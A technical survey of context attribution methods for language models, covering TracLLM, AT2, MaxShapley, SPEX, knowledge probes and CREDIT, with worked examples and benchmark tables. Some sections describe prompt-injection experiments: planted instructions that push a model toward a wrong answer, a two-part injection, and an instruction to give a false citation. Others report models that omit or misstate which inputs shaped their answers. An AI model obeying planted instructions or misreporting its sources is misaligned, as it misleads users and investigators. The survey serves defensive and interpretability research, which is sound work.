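The main experiments combined two search programs with three language models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. The search program's top-ranked document was not among the three that most influenced the model for 16% to 77.5% of the questions, depending on the combination and the dataset. A random ranking of ten documents would give 70%, so in the worst cases the two rankings were practically unrelated. The model may still have used the top-ranked document in these cases, because when several documents contain the answer, Shapley values divide the credit among them, and tiny differences decide which ones reach the top three.

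### TracLLM's search by halves

*TracLLM* addresses a harder case, in which someone has a suspicious answer from a long context and wants to find the few passages responsible. In a well-known incident, Google's AI Overviews suggested adding glue to pizza sauce because a joke from Reddit was among the texts given to the model. The TracLLM method looks for the K most influential passages, where the analyst chooses K:

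1. Halve the context repeatedly until there are more than K groups of neighbouring passages.
2. Score the groups with an ordinary attribution method, treating each group as one feature.
3. Keep the K groups with the highest scores and drop the rest.
4. Halve every remaining group that has more than one passage.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until all K groups are single passages.

For 200 passages and K = 5, the halving gives 2, 4 and then 8 groups, and stops there because 8 is more than 5. If we score the groups with Shapley values from 20 random orders, the search goes like this:

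| Round | Groups | Passages per group | Passages left in the prompt | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 25 | 200 | 142 |
| 2 | 10 | 12 or 13 | 125 | 182 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 or 7 | 60 to 65 | 182 |
| 4 | 10 | 3 or 4 | 30 to 35 | 182 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 or 2 | 15 to 20 | 182 |
| 6 | up to 10 | 1 | up to 10 | up to 182 |

The total is at most 1,052 runs, about a quarter of the 3,982 that sampled Shapley values need for single passages. The saving in words is larger, with the model processing about 3.7 million instead of 40 million, because the prompts soon become short. In general, the number of words grows in proportion to the length of the context, while for ordinary sampled Shapley values it grows with the square of that length.

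MExGen also works from large passages to small ones, but it keeps the passages it doesn't subdivide in the prompt, whereas TracLLM deletes the groups it drops. A passage's score in TracLLM's last round therefore measures its effect in a prompt of at most ten passages, which may differ from its effect in the original prompt of 200.

### Averaging the largest effects

TracLLM's search works with any scoring method, but ordinary scores proved too inaccurate, so TracLLM makes two changes to them. The first is to how it combines a passage's effects when passages are added in different orders. Suppose a model answers "Alice is taller than Charlie" from two passages, "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie". Each passage raises the answer's probability by 0.8 if the other is already present and by 0 otherwise. Its Shapley value is 0.4, because it adds nothing in half the orders.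 TracLLM averages only the largest 20% of the effects, which here gives 0.8.

The difference is greater when passages duplicate each other. If any one of five passages is enough to raise the probability from 0 to 1, each has an effect only when it comes before the other four, which happens in a fifth of the orders. Its Shapley value is therefore 0.2, while the average of its largest 20% of effects is 1. When the developers used Shapley values alone to find five planted documents, switching to the average of the largest effects raised precision, the share of returned passages that were planted, from 0.78 to 0.90. The gain was slight on another dataset.

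These averages are no longer Shapley values. The scores of the five duplicates add up to 5, although the probability rose by only 1. The change also inflates the scores of irrelevant passages. If such a passage moves the probability by a random amount between −0.05 and 0.05, its average effect is 0, but the largest 20% of its effects average 0.04. The scores can be used to rank passages, but their sizes don't measure how much of the answer each passage accounts for.

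The other change combines three scoring methods. The developers run the whole search three times, scoring groups of passages by the effect each group has by itself, by leave-one-out and by Shapley values. Each search returns K passages with scores, and all other passages get 0. The developers double the leave-one-out scores, which tend to be small, and give each passage the highest of its three scores. A passage that is sufficient by itself gets a high score from the first method even if it has duplicates, and a passage that is necessary for the answer gets a high score from leave-one-out.

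### A guarantee for two kinds of cause

*TracLLM* proves that the search finds all the responsible passages if the model gives the answer either exactly when all of them are present or exactly when at least one of them is. The theorem assumes exact Shapley values, a value function that is 1 if the model writes the original answer and 0 otherwise, and a K at least as large as the number of responsible passages.

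In the proof, a group without a responsible passage scores 0 because adding it never changes the output. A group with one has a positive score because adding it changes the output in at least one order. If all the responsible passages are necessary, this happens when the group comes last, and if one is enough, it happens when the group comes first. At most K groups can contain responsible passages, so the search keeps all of these groups in every round.

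The guarantee doesn't extend to mixtures of the two situations. In an earlier example, the model could find the answer from passages A and B together or from C and D together. Suppose A, B and D fall into one group and C into another. The first group is then enough for the answer, and adding C never changes it. C's group scores 0, like the irrelevant groups, so the search may drop it. If an analyst then deleted A and B from the original prompt, the model would still give the same answer, using C and D.

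The developers' solution for large attacks would also help here. If removing the K passages doesn't change the answer, they delete those passages and search again. With ten planted instructions and K = 5, this took 2.11 searches on average and reduced the attack's success rate from 79% to 1%.

The tested version estimates Shapley values from 20 orders and uses probabilities instead of a yes/no value, so irrelevant groups rarely score exactly 0. The theorem explains why the search can work, but experiments are needed to show that it does.

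### Results on planted passages

In the main experiments, the developers planted an instruction at five random places in a long text. The instruction told the model to give a particular wrong answer to the user's question. They cut the text into passages of 100 words, counted a passage as planted if it contained any part of an instruction, and had each method return five passages. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B on 100 questions from MuSiQue, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs. The contexts average about 11,000 words. The experiments ran on a server with four A100 graphics processors.

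| Method | Precision | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 4 |
| Sampled Shapley, 20 orders | 0.95 | 1,876 |
| ContextCite, 500 ablations | 0.72 | 411 |
| Sampled Shapley, 5 orders | 0.68 | 456 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192 |

TracLLM was much more precise than ContextCite and Shapley values given about the same amount of time. With 20 orders, Shapley values were just as precise as TracLLM but took more than four times as long. This difference in time grows with context length. For 40,000 words, Shapley values took 18 times as long, although the developers timed only one example of that length.

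Leave-one-out did badly because removing one copy of the planted instruction left four others in the context. The copies also made ContextCite's task harder. As in the earlier example with five copies of a date, few random subsets omit all five, so only about 16 of the 500 ablations would have shown what happens without the instruction.

Scoring each passage alone matched TracLLM in a hundredth of the time. Every planted passage with a complete instruction could produce the wrong answer by itself, which is what this method detects. The test therefore doesn't measure whether a method can find passages that work only in combination, and it gives no reason to run TracLLM for 400 seconds on this kind of attack. With a single planted instruction, TracLLM did better, finding an average of 93% of the planted passages across three datasets, compared with 84% for scoring passages alone.

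In another test, the attack needed two planted texts. One said that Bob's favorite phrase was "No idea", and the other told the model to answer the question with Bob's favorite phrase. The target was GPT-4o-mini, and TracLLM measured the overlap in wording between the new and original answers instead of the answer's probability. TracLLM found 95% of the planted passages, while scoring each passage alone found 14%. With two misleading documents that also worked only together, the figures were 91% and 36%. These results show that the search can find joint causes. ContextCite and ordinary Shapley values can also detect them, but the comparison didn't include either method, so it doesn't show that TracLLM is better.

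Two methods that use little compute and no ablations serve as baselines for the other results. Ranking the passages by their similarity in meaning to the output had a precision of 0.72 on MuSiQue, the same as ContextCite with 500 ablations. Asking GPT-4o which passages had led to the answer had a precision of 0.74. This fell to 0.56 when the planted text also included an instruction to cite it under a false number, so an investigator can't rely on a model's own citations after an attack.

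TracLLM still takes almost seven minutes per answer on powerful hardware. The paper recommends it for tasks where speed is not the main concern, such as debugging and investigating attacks.

### Cheaper leave-one-out scores

AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out and did well on the Qwen models in the 2026 retest of ContextCite. According to Liaw and colleagues, it reduces computation through caching, hierarchical attribution and proxy models.

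Caching works because what a language model computes for a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. If we delete passage 150 of 200, the results for the first 149 passages stay valid, and we only need to recompute the last 50. Over all 200 deletions, this saves about half of the work.

The hierarchy works as it does in MExGen and, like MExGen, can miss duplicated facts. With 20 sections of 10 passages each, we could remove each section once, then remove single passages only within the three most influential sections. This takes 50 runs, instead of the 200 needed to remove every passage once.

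A proxy is a smaller model that stands in for the original during the ablations. A model with 1 billion parameters needs roughly an eighth of the computation of one with 8 billion. The analyst also needs access only to the proxy, and can choose one that returns probabilities. But the scores describe the proxy, so they are useful only if both models rely on the same passages.

Even with all three savings, AttriBoT needs at least one run for each section or passage it scores, so longer contexts still need more runs.

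Liaw and colleagues' own algorithm, which they call sketching, avoids this. It gives each token i a number wᵢ between 0 and 1, where 0 leaves the token in place, 1 removes it, and values in between fade it out. Let φ(w) be the explained score. If only token i is removed, a Taylor series gives

φ(eᵢ) = φ(0) + Gᵢ + ½Hᵢᵢ + …

where eᵢ is the list with a one for token i and zeros elsewhere, G is the gradient at the full prompt, and H is the table of second derivatives. One run forward and one backward give Gᵢ for every token. The gradient alone is often a poor estimate, as gradient times input showed, so the algorithm also needs the later terms. But for a prompt of 20,000 tokens, H has 400 million entries.

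Only the diagonal entries Hᵢᵢ matter, and random directions can estimate them all at once. Take two tokens, with H₁₁ = 4, H₂₂ = 2 and H₁₂ = H₂₁ = 1. A program can multiply H by a list of numbers g by differentiating the gradient computation in the direction g, without writing out the whole table. For g = (1, 1), the product is (5, 3). For g = (1, −1), it is (3, −1), and multiplying each entry by the matching entry of g gives (3, 1). The average of (5, 3) and (3, 1) is (4, 2), the diagonal. The off-diagonal entries cancel because their signs vary at random. Liaw and colleagues use random complex numbers instead of 1 and −1 to estimate the higher terms in a similar way.

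With few random directions, the cancellation is incomplete, so the guarantee needs an assumption called stability, which requires the combined size of all the terms of each order to shrink quickly as the order rises, within a limit that doesn't depend on the prompt's length. The algorithm can then estimate all the leave-one-out values to within an error proportional to ε, with a probability of 99%. The number of calls is proportional to √(log(1/ε))/ε, regardless of the prompt's length. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.05 takes about 2.3 times as many calls. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access can reduce the number of calls by more than a constant factor.

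A call takes more compute than an ordinary run because it includes the gradient and several higher derivatives, and longer prompts still make each call slower. The analyst must also be able to differentiate through the model. In tests on Llama-3.2-1B, Liaw and colleagues found that the terms shrank in a way consistent with stability, and they report accurate leave-one-out estimates on a small retrieval task. Results from a model with 1 billion parameters are weak evidence about much larger ones. The stability assumption also depends on how one fades out a token. Liaw and colleagues gradually mask the token in the attention layers, and note that other ways may not satisfy stability.

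### Learning weights for attention heads (AT2)

Sketching still needs several calls for every answer. In 2025, Cohen-Wang and colleagues moved nearly all the computation to a training phase that happens once per model. Their method, AT2 (Attribution with Attention), starts from the finding that some attention heads reveal much more than others about which text a model uses. It gives each head h a coefficient θₕ and scores a passage s by

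score(s) = Σ θₕ · aₕ(s)

where aₕ(s) is the attention that head h gives to all the tokens of s, averaged over the tokens of the answer.

Suppose a model has two heads, and we want to explain the statement that the product launch takes place in Leeds:

| Passage | Head 1 | Head 2 | Plain average | Score with θ = 1 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.06 |
| Venue | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
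| Lunch | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.375 | 0.12 |

The plain average ranks the irrelevant lunch passage first because head 2 gives it so much attention. When head 2 has a small coefficient, the venue passage ranks first by a wide margin.

To find the coefficients θ, Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran 32 random ablations on each of 2,000 examples and chose the values whose scores best predicted the logit of the answer's probability. This takes about 64,000 runs, as many as it would take to attribute 1,000 answers using 64 ablations each. Once the coefficients are set, a new answer needs no ablations. On one A100 processor, computing the scores for Llama-3.1-8B took less than half as long as a single run of the model, even when the program had to reconstruct attention weights that the model's software had not stored.

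The researchers compared AT2 with linear fits that used 32 to 256 ablations for each answer, on four datasets of questions and news summaries. They evaluated each method by the drop in log-probability after removing its five highest-scoring sources, and by the linear datamodeling score. AT2 was about as accurate as linear fits with many ablations, including on Phi-3.5-mini, where simply averaging the attention weights did poorly. Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, and coefficients learned on single tokens also worked for whole sentences.

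Many reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and AT2 can treat these steps as features too. AT2 was similarly accurate for DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, one such model. On HotpotQA, keeping only the passages with the highest AT2 scores and asking the question again improved the answers more than selecting passages with a 32-ablation fit.

AT2 needs the model's attention weights, or the internal values used to compute them, so it doesn't work through an ordinary commercial API. It also needs separate coefficients for each model. Because its training ablations remove about half of the tokens at random, AT2 shares ContextCite's weakness when a prompt repeats a fact many times.

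### A surrogate trained on text alone

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) also moves the computation to a training phase, but its method needs only the prompts and the answers. It trains two small networks. The first gives each pair of prompt and answer a number called the energy, and learns to give real pairs from the target model a lower energy than mismatched ones. The training hides parts of the prompt and the answer and pairs the rest with pieces of other conversations, to make the network compare details.

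The second network learns to select the prompt sentences behind a chosen sentence of the answer. Its training minimises

energy(selected sentences, answer sentence) − energy(other sentences, answer sentence) + a penalty for selecting many sentences

The selected sentences should therefore fit the answer sentence well, and the rest should fit it badly. The system has 181 million parameters, a small fraction of the number in the models it explains. After training, each explanation takes one run of the second network and no calls to the target model.

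On questions answered by GPT-4o-mini, the sentence the method ranked first was among the top choices five larger language models gave when prompted in 64% to 75% of cases. This agreement measures plausibility, while a comparison with ablations on Llama-3.1-8B, which wrote short biographies from lists of facts, is more informative about faithfulness. The method's first choice had one of the two highest leave-one-out scores 58% of the time, but the sentence with the highest leave-one-out score was among the method's top choices only 26% of the time. Rezaee and colleagues attribute a similar asymmetry between their method and the larger models to the penalty, which makes the method select few sentences.

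The basic training teaches the networks which prompts and answers go together, but not what the target model writes when a sentence is missing. Rezaee and colleagues offer an optional step that queries the target model with shortened prompts. They describe their approach as observational rather than causal, so it can select a sentence that supports the answer but did not influence it.

### Scores as a basis for payment (MaxShapley)

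Search engines that write answers send fewer visitors to the websites they draw on. *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) proposes scores that could determine how much each site should earn. Completeness is weakly justified for explanations, but it makes sense here because there is a fixed sum to divide.

Their method never removes a source from the prompt. A language model, which need not be the one that wrote the answer, splits the answer into key points and rates how well each source supports each point. If vᵢⱼ is the rating of source i for point j, and wⱼ is the weight of the point, the value of a set S of sources is

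v(S) = Σ wⱼ · (highest vᵢⱼ among the sources in S)

Suppose an answer has two equally weighted points, the date and the venue of an event. Source A supports the date with a rating of 1.0, source B supports it with 0.6, and source C supports only the venue, with 0.9. For the date, A and B share the part up to 0.6 equally, and A alone gets the part from 0.6 to 1.0. That gives A 0.7 and B 0.3. For the venue, C gets the full 0.9. Each point counts for half, so the final scores are 0.35 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.45 for C, which add up to the total value of 0.95.

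These are exact Shapley values for this game. Additivity lets us treat each point separately, and the calculation for a single point only requires sorting the ratings. Once the ratings exist, the method needs no more language model calls, so it works with any search engine that shows its answer and sources.

Patel and colleagues tested MaxShapley with GPT-4.1 nano on 295 questions, each with six sources. For comparison, they computed exact Shapley values by generating a new answer from each of the 64 subsets of sources and having a language model grade it. On MuSiQue, the sources that MaxShapley scored highest closely matched those that people had marked as relevant, with a Jaccard index of 0.88 (1 means the sets are identical). MaxShapley used 5.4% of the tokens that the exact calculation did, and KernelSHAP needed 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley for similar quality. MaxShapley's rankings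 correlated strongly with the exact ones on two datasets and moderately on the third.

Neither standard of comparison is fully reliable. The grades were erratic, and two answers that people would consider equivalent got average grades of 0.3 and 1.0. On two datasets, MaxShapley agreed with the human labels better than the exact Shapley values did, which probably reflects noise in the grades more than fairness. The human labels record whether a source is relevant, which is close to what the language model rates in MaxShapley.

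The scores are therefore corroborative. If two websites support the same sentence equally well, each gets half the credit, even if the model took the sentence from only one of them. Whether this is fair depends on what publishers are paid for. A publisher paid when a search engine uses an article would need evidence from ablations, while one paid for having published the information could accept MaxShapley's division.

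## When passage scores mislead

Ablation scores can also mislead when two websites support the same sentence, because removing one leaves the other in place. The same information may also have been in the model's training data, and removing passages doesn't undo that training.

### Pairwise interactions

In two earlier examples, passages A and B together raise the probability of an answer from 0.1 to 0.9. Whichever passage is added first contributes the whole 0.8 if either is enough, while the second contributes it if the model needs both. Averaging over the two orders gives each passage a Shapley value of 0.4 in both examples. But someone shortening the prompt can delete A without lowering the probability only if B is enough by itself.

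The pairwise interaction distinguishes the two cases:

I(A, B) = v(A, B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none)

| | v(none) | v(A) | v(B) | v(A, B) | Shapley value of each | I(A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either suffices | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| Both needed | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | +0.8 |

A negative interaction means the passages overlap, and a positive one means they work together. If the interaction is zero, their effects add up. With two passages, a passage's Shapley value is its effect when alone plus half the interaction. That is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 if either passage suffices and 0 + 0.4 = 0.4 if the model needs both, so the Shapley value doesn't distinguish the two cases.

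In a longer prompt, the interaction between two passages depends on which other passages are present. In the earlier four-passage example, the model can answer from A and B together or from C and D together. If we start from an empty context, A and B have an interaction of 0.8, while A and C have none. If we start from the full prompt and remove passages, A and B have an interaction of 0, because the model can still answer from C and D. A and C have an interaction of −0.8, because removing both leaves no complete pair. An analyst therefore has to state the starting point or average over many starting points.

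Once the leave-one-out scores are known, testing a pair of passages takes one more run, with both removed. Ten passages have 45 pairs, which is manageable, but a context of 1,000 sentences has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three.

### SPEX and ProxySPEX

*SPEX* (2025) presents a method of the same name that searches for interactions in inputs with more than 1,000 features. Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026), who helped develop it, explain in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* that it relies on two regularities: relatively few interactions have much effect on the output, and those that do usually involve only a few features.

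SPEX uses a Fourier decomposition, which writes v as a sum with one term for each group T of passages:

v(S) = Σ F(T) · (−1)^(number of passages in both S and T)

In the example where either passage suffices, the constant term is 0.7, and the terms for A, for B and for the pair are all −0.2. If the model needs both passages, the constant term is 0.3, the terms for A and B are still −0.2 each, and the pair's term is +0.2. The pair's term, a quarter of the interaction, again distinguishes the two cases.

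SPEX finds the large terms without running every subset. It chooses ablations that mix many terms together, then works out which of those terms are large. Suppose there are three passages, and apart from the constant only the pair A, B has a large term. If we always remove A and C together, four runs give us the sum of the terms for A, B and for B, C, but not the separate terms. If we always remove B and C together, we get the sum of the terms for A, B and for A, C. Both sums are large, and only the term for A, B is in both. This takes six different runs instead of eight. The saving is much larger with hundreds of passages, as long as few terms are large. Error-correcting codes use a similar method to locate a few corrupted bits in a long message.

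*ProxySPEX* (2025) uses a third regularity, hierarchy. If a group of three features matters, the pairs and single features within it usually matter too. Decision trees suit this pattern because each branch adds one feature at a time. ProxySPEX fits boosted trees to the ablation results and then extracts the interactions from the trees. It matches SPEX with about a tenth of the ablations, and it reconstructs a language model's outputs 20% more faithfully than methods that give each feature a single score.

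Butler and colleagues also tested SPEX on the trolley problem, a moral dilemma about diverting a runaway tram, which they rewrote to have a clear correct answer. GPT-4o mini gave that answer only 8% of the time. SHAP attributed the errors to single occurrences of "trolley", but replacing them with "tram" or "streetcar" had little effect. SPEX found a strong interaction among the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Replacing all four words with synonyms made the model answer correctly almost every time. This test on the model itself confirms the finding, though only for a single example.

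The evidence on joint passages is weaker. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that the evaluation on HotpotQA's multi-document questions compared SPEX's results with words people had marked as supporting facts. Those annotations only list the facts, so they can't confirm that the model needed two of them together. The paper also notes that researchers have tested SPEX on only a handful of datasets.

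SPEX can also fail when many interactions matter, as happens with heavy duplication. If any one of five passages is enough to raise the probability from 0.1 to 0.9, the Fourier sum has 31 terms besides the constant, one for every nonempty group of copies. Each term has a size of only 0.025, so none is easy to find. With two copies, there are only three such terms, each of size 0.2.

### Additive scores for transformers

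An additive model is a formula that adds up a separate score for each token. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (2024) proves that no single-layer transformer can exactly match an additive model on every text that fits in its context window, unless the additive model gives no weight to any token after the first position.

The proof compares texts that repeat one token a different number of times. If "good" adds 1 to an additive score, "good good" gets 2 and "good good good" gets 3. But attention computes a weighted average, and an average of identical items is the same however many there are. Without position information, the transformer therefore gives the same output for all three texts.

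Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a page of notes for a university course, concludes that people should use LIME and SHAP cautiously on transformers and prefer gradient-based methods. The caution is reasonable, but the preference doesn't follow. Shapley values don't require an additive model, since they divide whatever change the model produces, and LIME only needs to approximate the model well near one input. Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based method, also hides interactions because it returns one number per feature. The theorem shows that an additive formula must be wrong for some texts, but it doesn't show how large the error is for a given prompt. ContextCite's additive formula, for example, predicted the order of random removals well in the 2026 retest.

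### Duplicated facts

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Context Pruning*, show what duplication does to leave-one-out scores. They trained a small network to rate how useful a set of sentences is for answering a question, and used its ratings as v(S). In one constructed example, the question asks for the current standard dose of a painkiller and who issued it. Six of the ten sentences are enough to show the pattern:

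| Content of the sentence | Leave-one-out | Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| The dose has changed to 8 mg | 0 | 0.7 |
| The 8 mg dose is in force | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Gu Ning issued the update | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gu Ning issued the 8 mg adjustment | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| The old 5 mg rule no longer applies | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Hallway lights dim after 22:00 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Leave-one-out gives the four sentences that contain the answer about the same scores as the sentence about hallway lights. These scores are for the small network, not a language model, and Chen and colleagues designed the example to expose this failure. On ordinary benchmarks, Shapley values and leave-one-out were almost equally good at ranking supporting sentences above others. On HotpotQA, for instance, their AUCs were 0.784 and 0.779, respectively, and leave-one-out was faster.

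Benchmarks may understate the problem because the way researchers build them can filter out questions on which leave-one-out fails. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examines a procedure that masks each element of a page in turn, keeps the element whose removal makes the answer least likely, and discards ambiguous cases. Of 145 questions about single pages, the procedure kept 68% of those whose fact appeared only once, but 37% of those whose fact had a copy. Only 30 questions had a copy, so the second figure is rough, but a lower rate is expected because masking one copy leaves the other in place.

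*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) proposes a method called RISE to keep repeated text from getting extra credit. RISE credits a passage only with what the rest of the context can't supply, which suits someone deciding what to cut from a prompt. But someone who notices a wrong date in an answer needs to find every document with that date, because correcting only one won't correct the answer.

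An analyst who suspects duplication can treat similar passages as one feature. For example, if two documents give the same meeting date, removing both at once reveals the influence that leave-one-out misses. Searching for similar wording will find such groups, though it can miss a passage that only implies the shared fact.

### Knowledge the model already has

A passage also scores near zero when it only repeats what the model learned in training, as in the earlier example of the capital of France. Trinh and colleagues studied this by comparing models before and after fine-tuning, or further training, on a collection of cybersecurity texts. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions answered without context from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama-3-8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B. A passage that added information for the base model could therefore repeat what the fine-tuned model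 had already learned.

Their dataset has 1,987 questions, each with six passages in random order. Three passages come from the fine-tuning texts and three from texts the researchers kept out of fine-tuning. They tested ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley. TokenShapley compares the model's internal numbers for each answer token with those for the context tokens and turns the similarities into Shapley values.

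One metric measures whether a method ranks the passages in the same order for both models. With ρ = 0.5, it is

consistency = (1 − ρ) Σ ρ^(d−1) · (share of the top d passages that both rankings have in common)

where the sum runs over the ranks d. The top rank gets half the weight, so two rankings that differ only in swapping their top two passages score 0.5. By our calculation, two random rankings of six passages would average about 0.3.

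Another metric measures the quality of the top-ranked passages on the base model. Suppose accuracy is 50% without context and 70% with all of it. If the top passage alone gives 60%, it recovers half of the gain. If accuracy is 65% without that passage, removing it loses a quarter of the gain. The quality score is the geometric mean of the two fractions, √(0.5 × 0.25) = 0.35. The table gives both metrics, with quality for the single top passage:

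| Method | Consistency, Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Quality, Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.46 |

Fine-tuning thus reordered the passages considerably under every method, and the lowest values are barely above chance. TracLLM found the most useful passages on the base models, but its rankings were among the least stable. With the top two or three passages instead of one, it still had the highest quality in four of six cases. The quality scores are rough, however. For three of the methods on Llama-3-8B, all the fractions are multiples of one eighth, which suggests that the context improved accuracy on only a few questions.

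The scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, which depend on the answer's probability, fell after fine-tuning. TokenShapley's scores hardly changed, but its rankings were still inconsistent.

Trinh and colleagues then tested whether the scores reveal which passages the model had already learned. They converted each method's scores into labels, assuming that if a relevant passage has little effect, the model already knows its content. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, for example, a passage counted as known if it had less than an equal share of the total positive score. The proportion of correct labels was close to 0.5 for every method and model, the same as guessing, with a best result of 0.52.

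### Whether the low score is an error

Trinh and colleagues consider the low scores unfaithful. In their view, a passage that supports a correct answer contributes to it whether or not the model has learned the same fact, so fine-tuning shouldn't change the passage's score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues, by contrast, hold that a passage deserves no credit for an answer the model would have given without it.

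The disagreement has the same structure as the one over duplicates. Suppose the base model gives an answer a probability of 0.1 without the passage, and that adding the passage, fine-tuning the model, or doing both raises it to 0.9. The passage and the learned knowledge then have an interaction of −0.8. If both counted as features, each would get a Shapley value of 0.4. But ordinary context attribution scores only passages, and the fine-tuned weights are present in every run, so the passage gets 0 under any summary rule.

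A score of 0 is correct if the question is whether the answer would have been different without the passage. A ranking that stays the same after fine-tuning would then be wrong, since the passage has lost its effect. The test with source labels is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it includes only questions that the fine-tuned model answers correctly without context, so even a passage it has never seen may have little effect. Removing a passage measures its influence, and there's no reason this should show whether the passage was in the training data.

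A score of 0 is not evidence that the passage is irrelevant or unsupportive. Trinh and colleagues warn that a system could discard the text a person needs to check the answer, and that rewards such as SelfCite's have the same weakness. Reporting the answer's probability when the model is given no context helps, because a high value suggests that the model learned the answer during training.

However, neither number shows whether the model read the fact from the passage or recalled it. The model might have copied the answer from the passage even though it could have produced the same words from memory. In *Cited but Unused*, leave-one-out was weak at telling the two sources apart. Removing the whole context did somewhat better, with an AUC of 0.62 to 0.75 across six models. ContextCite reached only 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B, slightly below leave-one-out on the same statements and no better than guessing.

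### Probes for context and memory

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained probes on the model's internal states to classify whether an answer came from the context or from the weights. Each training example left only one source available. The researchers took names from Wikipedia passages and used three prompts to test whether the model could recall each name without the passage. If it could, they deleted the name from the passage, so the model had to rely on its weights. Otherwise they left the name in, so the model had to get it from the passage.

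This produced about 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The main probe takes a weighted average h̄ of the model's internal numbers over all its layers and computes

p = σ(w · h̄ + b)

where p is the probability that the answer came from memory, w and b are learned, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The macro-F1 score, an accuracy measure that gives both sources equal weight, was 0.91 to 0.92 at the first word fragment of the answer and 0.94 to 0.96 at the end of the name. Classifiers that saw only the text reached 0.65 to 0.68, so wording explains part of the result but not most of it.

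The probe also worked on other questions. When Brink and colleagues paired facts the model knew with irrelevant passages, the probe classified 92% of the answers as coming from memory, so the mere presence of context didn't mislead it. It did worse, scoring 0.72, when the irrelevant passage happened to contain the answer's exact words.

When the model could answer without the passage and the passage also contained the answer, the probe classified 87.1% of the answers as coming from the context. Ablation gives the passage a score near zero in these cases, but the probe's result suggests that models often take from the passage an answer they could have produced without it. However, the probe's training included no such cases, and nobody has an independent record of which source the model used. Given the test with matching words, some of the 87.1% may only reflect that the answer appeared in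 the passage.

Probes also can't identify which passage the model used, and each model needs its own probe. Brink and colleagues found that answers from the wrong source were more often false, but that using the right source didn't guarantee a correct answer. Probes therefore complement passage scores. A probe can suggest that an answer came from the context, and an analyst can then ablate groups of passages to look for the ones the model used.

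### Asking the model for its sources

Asking the model what its answer relied on is simpler, but the model generates its reply from the prompt and the answer, as it does any other text. That input doesn't include what the model would have written without a given passage. The model may name a source because it looks relevant or agrees with the answer, even if removing that source wouldn't have changed the answer.

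In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. In their main test, a user suggests an answer to a question, and the model must end its reply with a line naming any information it relied on, or "none". The researchers then remove the suggestion and generate four new answers. The suggestion counts as influential if the model originally gave the suggested answer but gives it at most once in the four new runs. It counts as non-influential if the model originally gave a different answer, or if it gives the suggested answer at least three times in the new runs. The researchers exclude the remaining cases.

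An omission is a failure to name influential information, and a false attribution names information that was not influential. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on the two kinds of case, so a model that always or never names the suggestion scores 0.50. The table gives results for some of the models on 1,708 questions:

| Model | Named when influential | Named when not influential | Balanced accuracy |
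|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 68% | 10% | 0.79 |

Nine of the eleven commercial models mentioned a suggestion in at most 31% of the cases where it changed their answer. GPT-5 mini did so much more often, but it mentioned suggestions that made no difference almost as often. Suggestions seldom changed these models' answers, so the rates are based on 126 to 396 such cases per model.

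CREDIT, the training method in the last row, uses the removal test to produce its labels. The model answers a question, and the researchers measure whether the supplied information influenced the answer. They rewrite only the final line to match the result, then fine-tune the model on its own answers with the corrected lines. The training covers user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI system.

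On a smaller test of 105 questions, CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy from 0.49 to 0.86. Omissions fell from 100% to 14%, while false attributions rose from 1% to 14%. Training with shuffled labels left the score at 0.50, so the improvement didn't come from learning the format. Teaching the model to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning raised accuracy there to 0.74 but left it at 0.50 in the final answer, so a user who sees only the answer would not have benefited.

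These overall scores make the task look easier than it is. A rule that names the suggestion whenever the answer matches it would score 0.76 to 0.89, because models rarely give a wrong suggested answer unless the suggestion influenced them. In the harder cases, where the answer matches the suggestion but the model might have given it anyway, the three main models trained with CREDIT scored between 0.69 and 0.82, while the simple rule would score 0.50.

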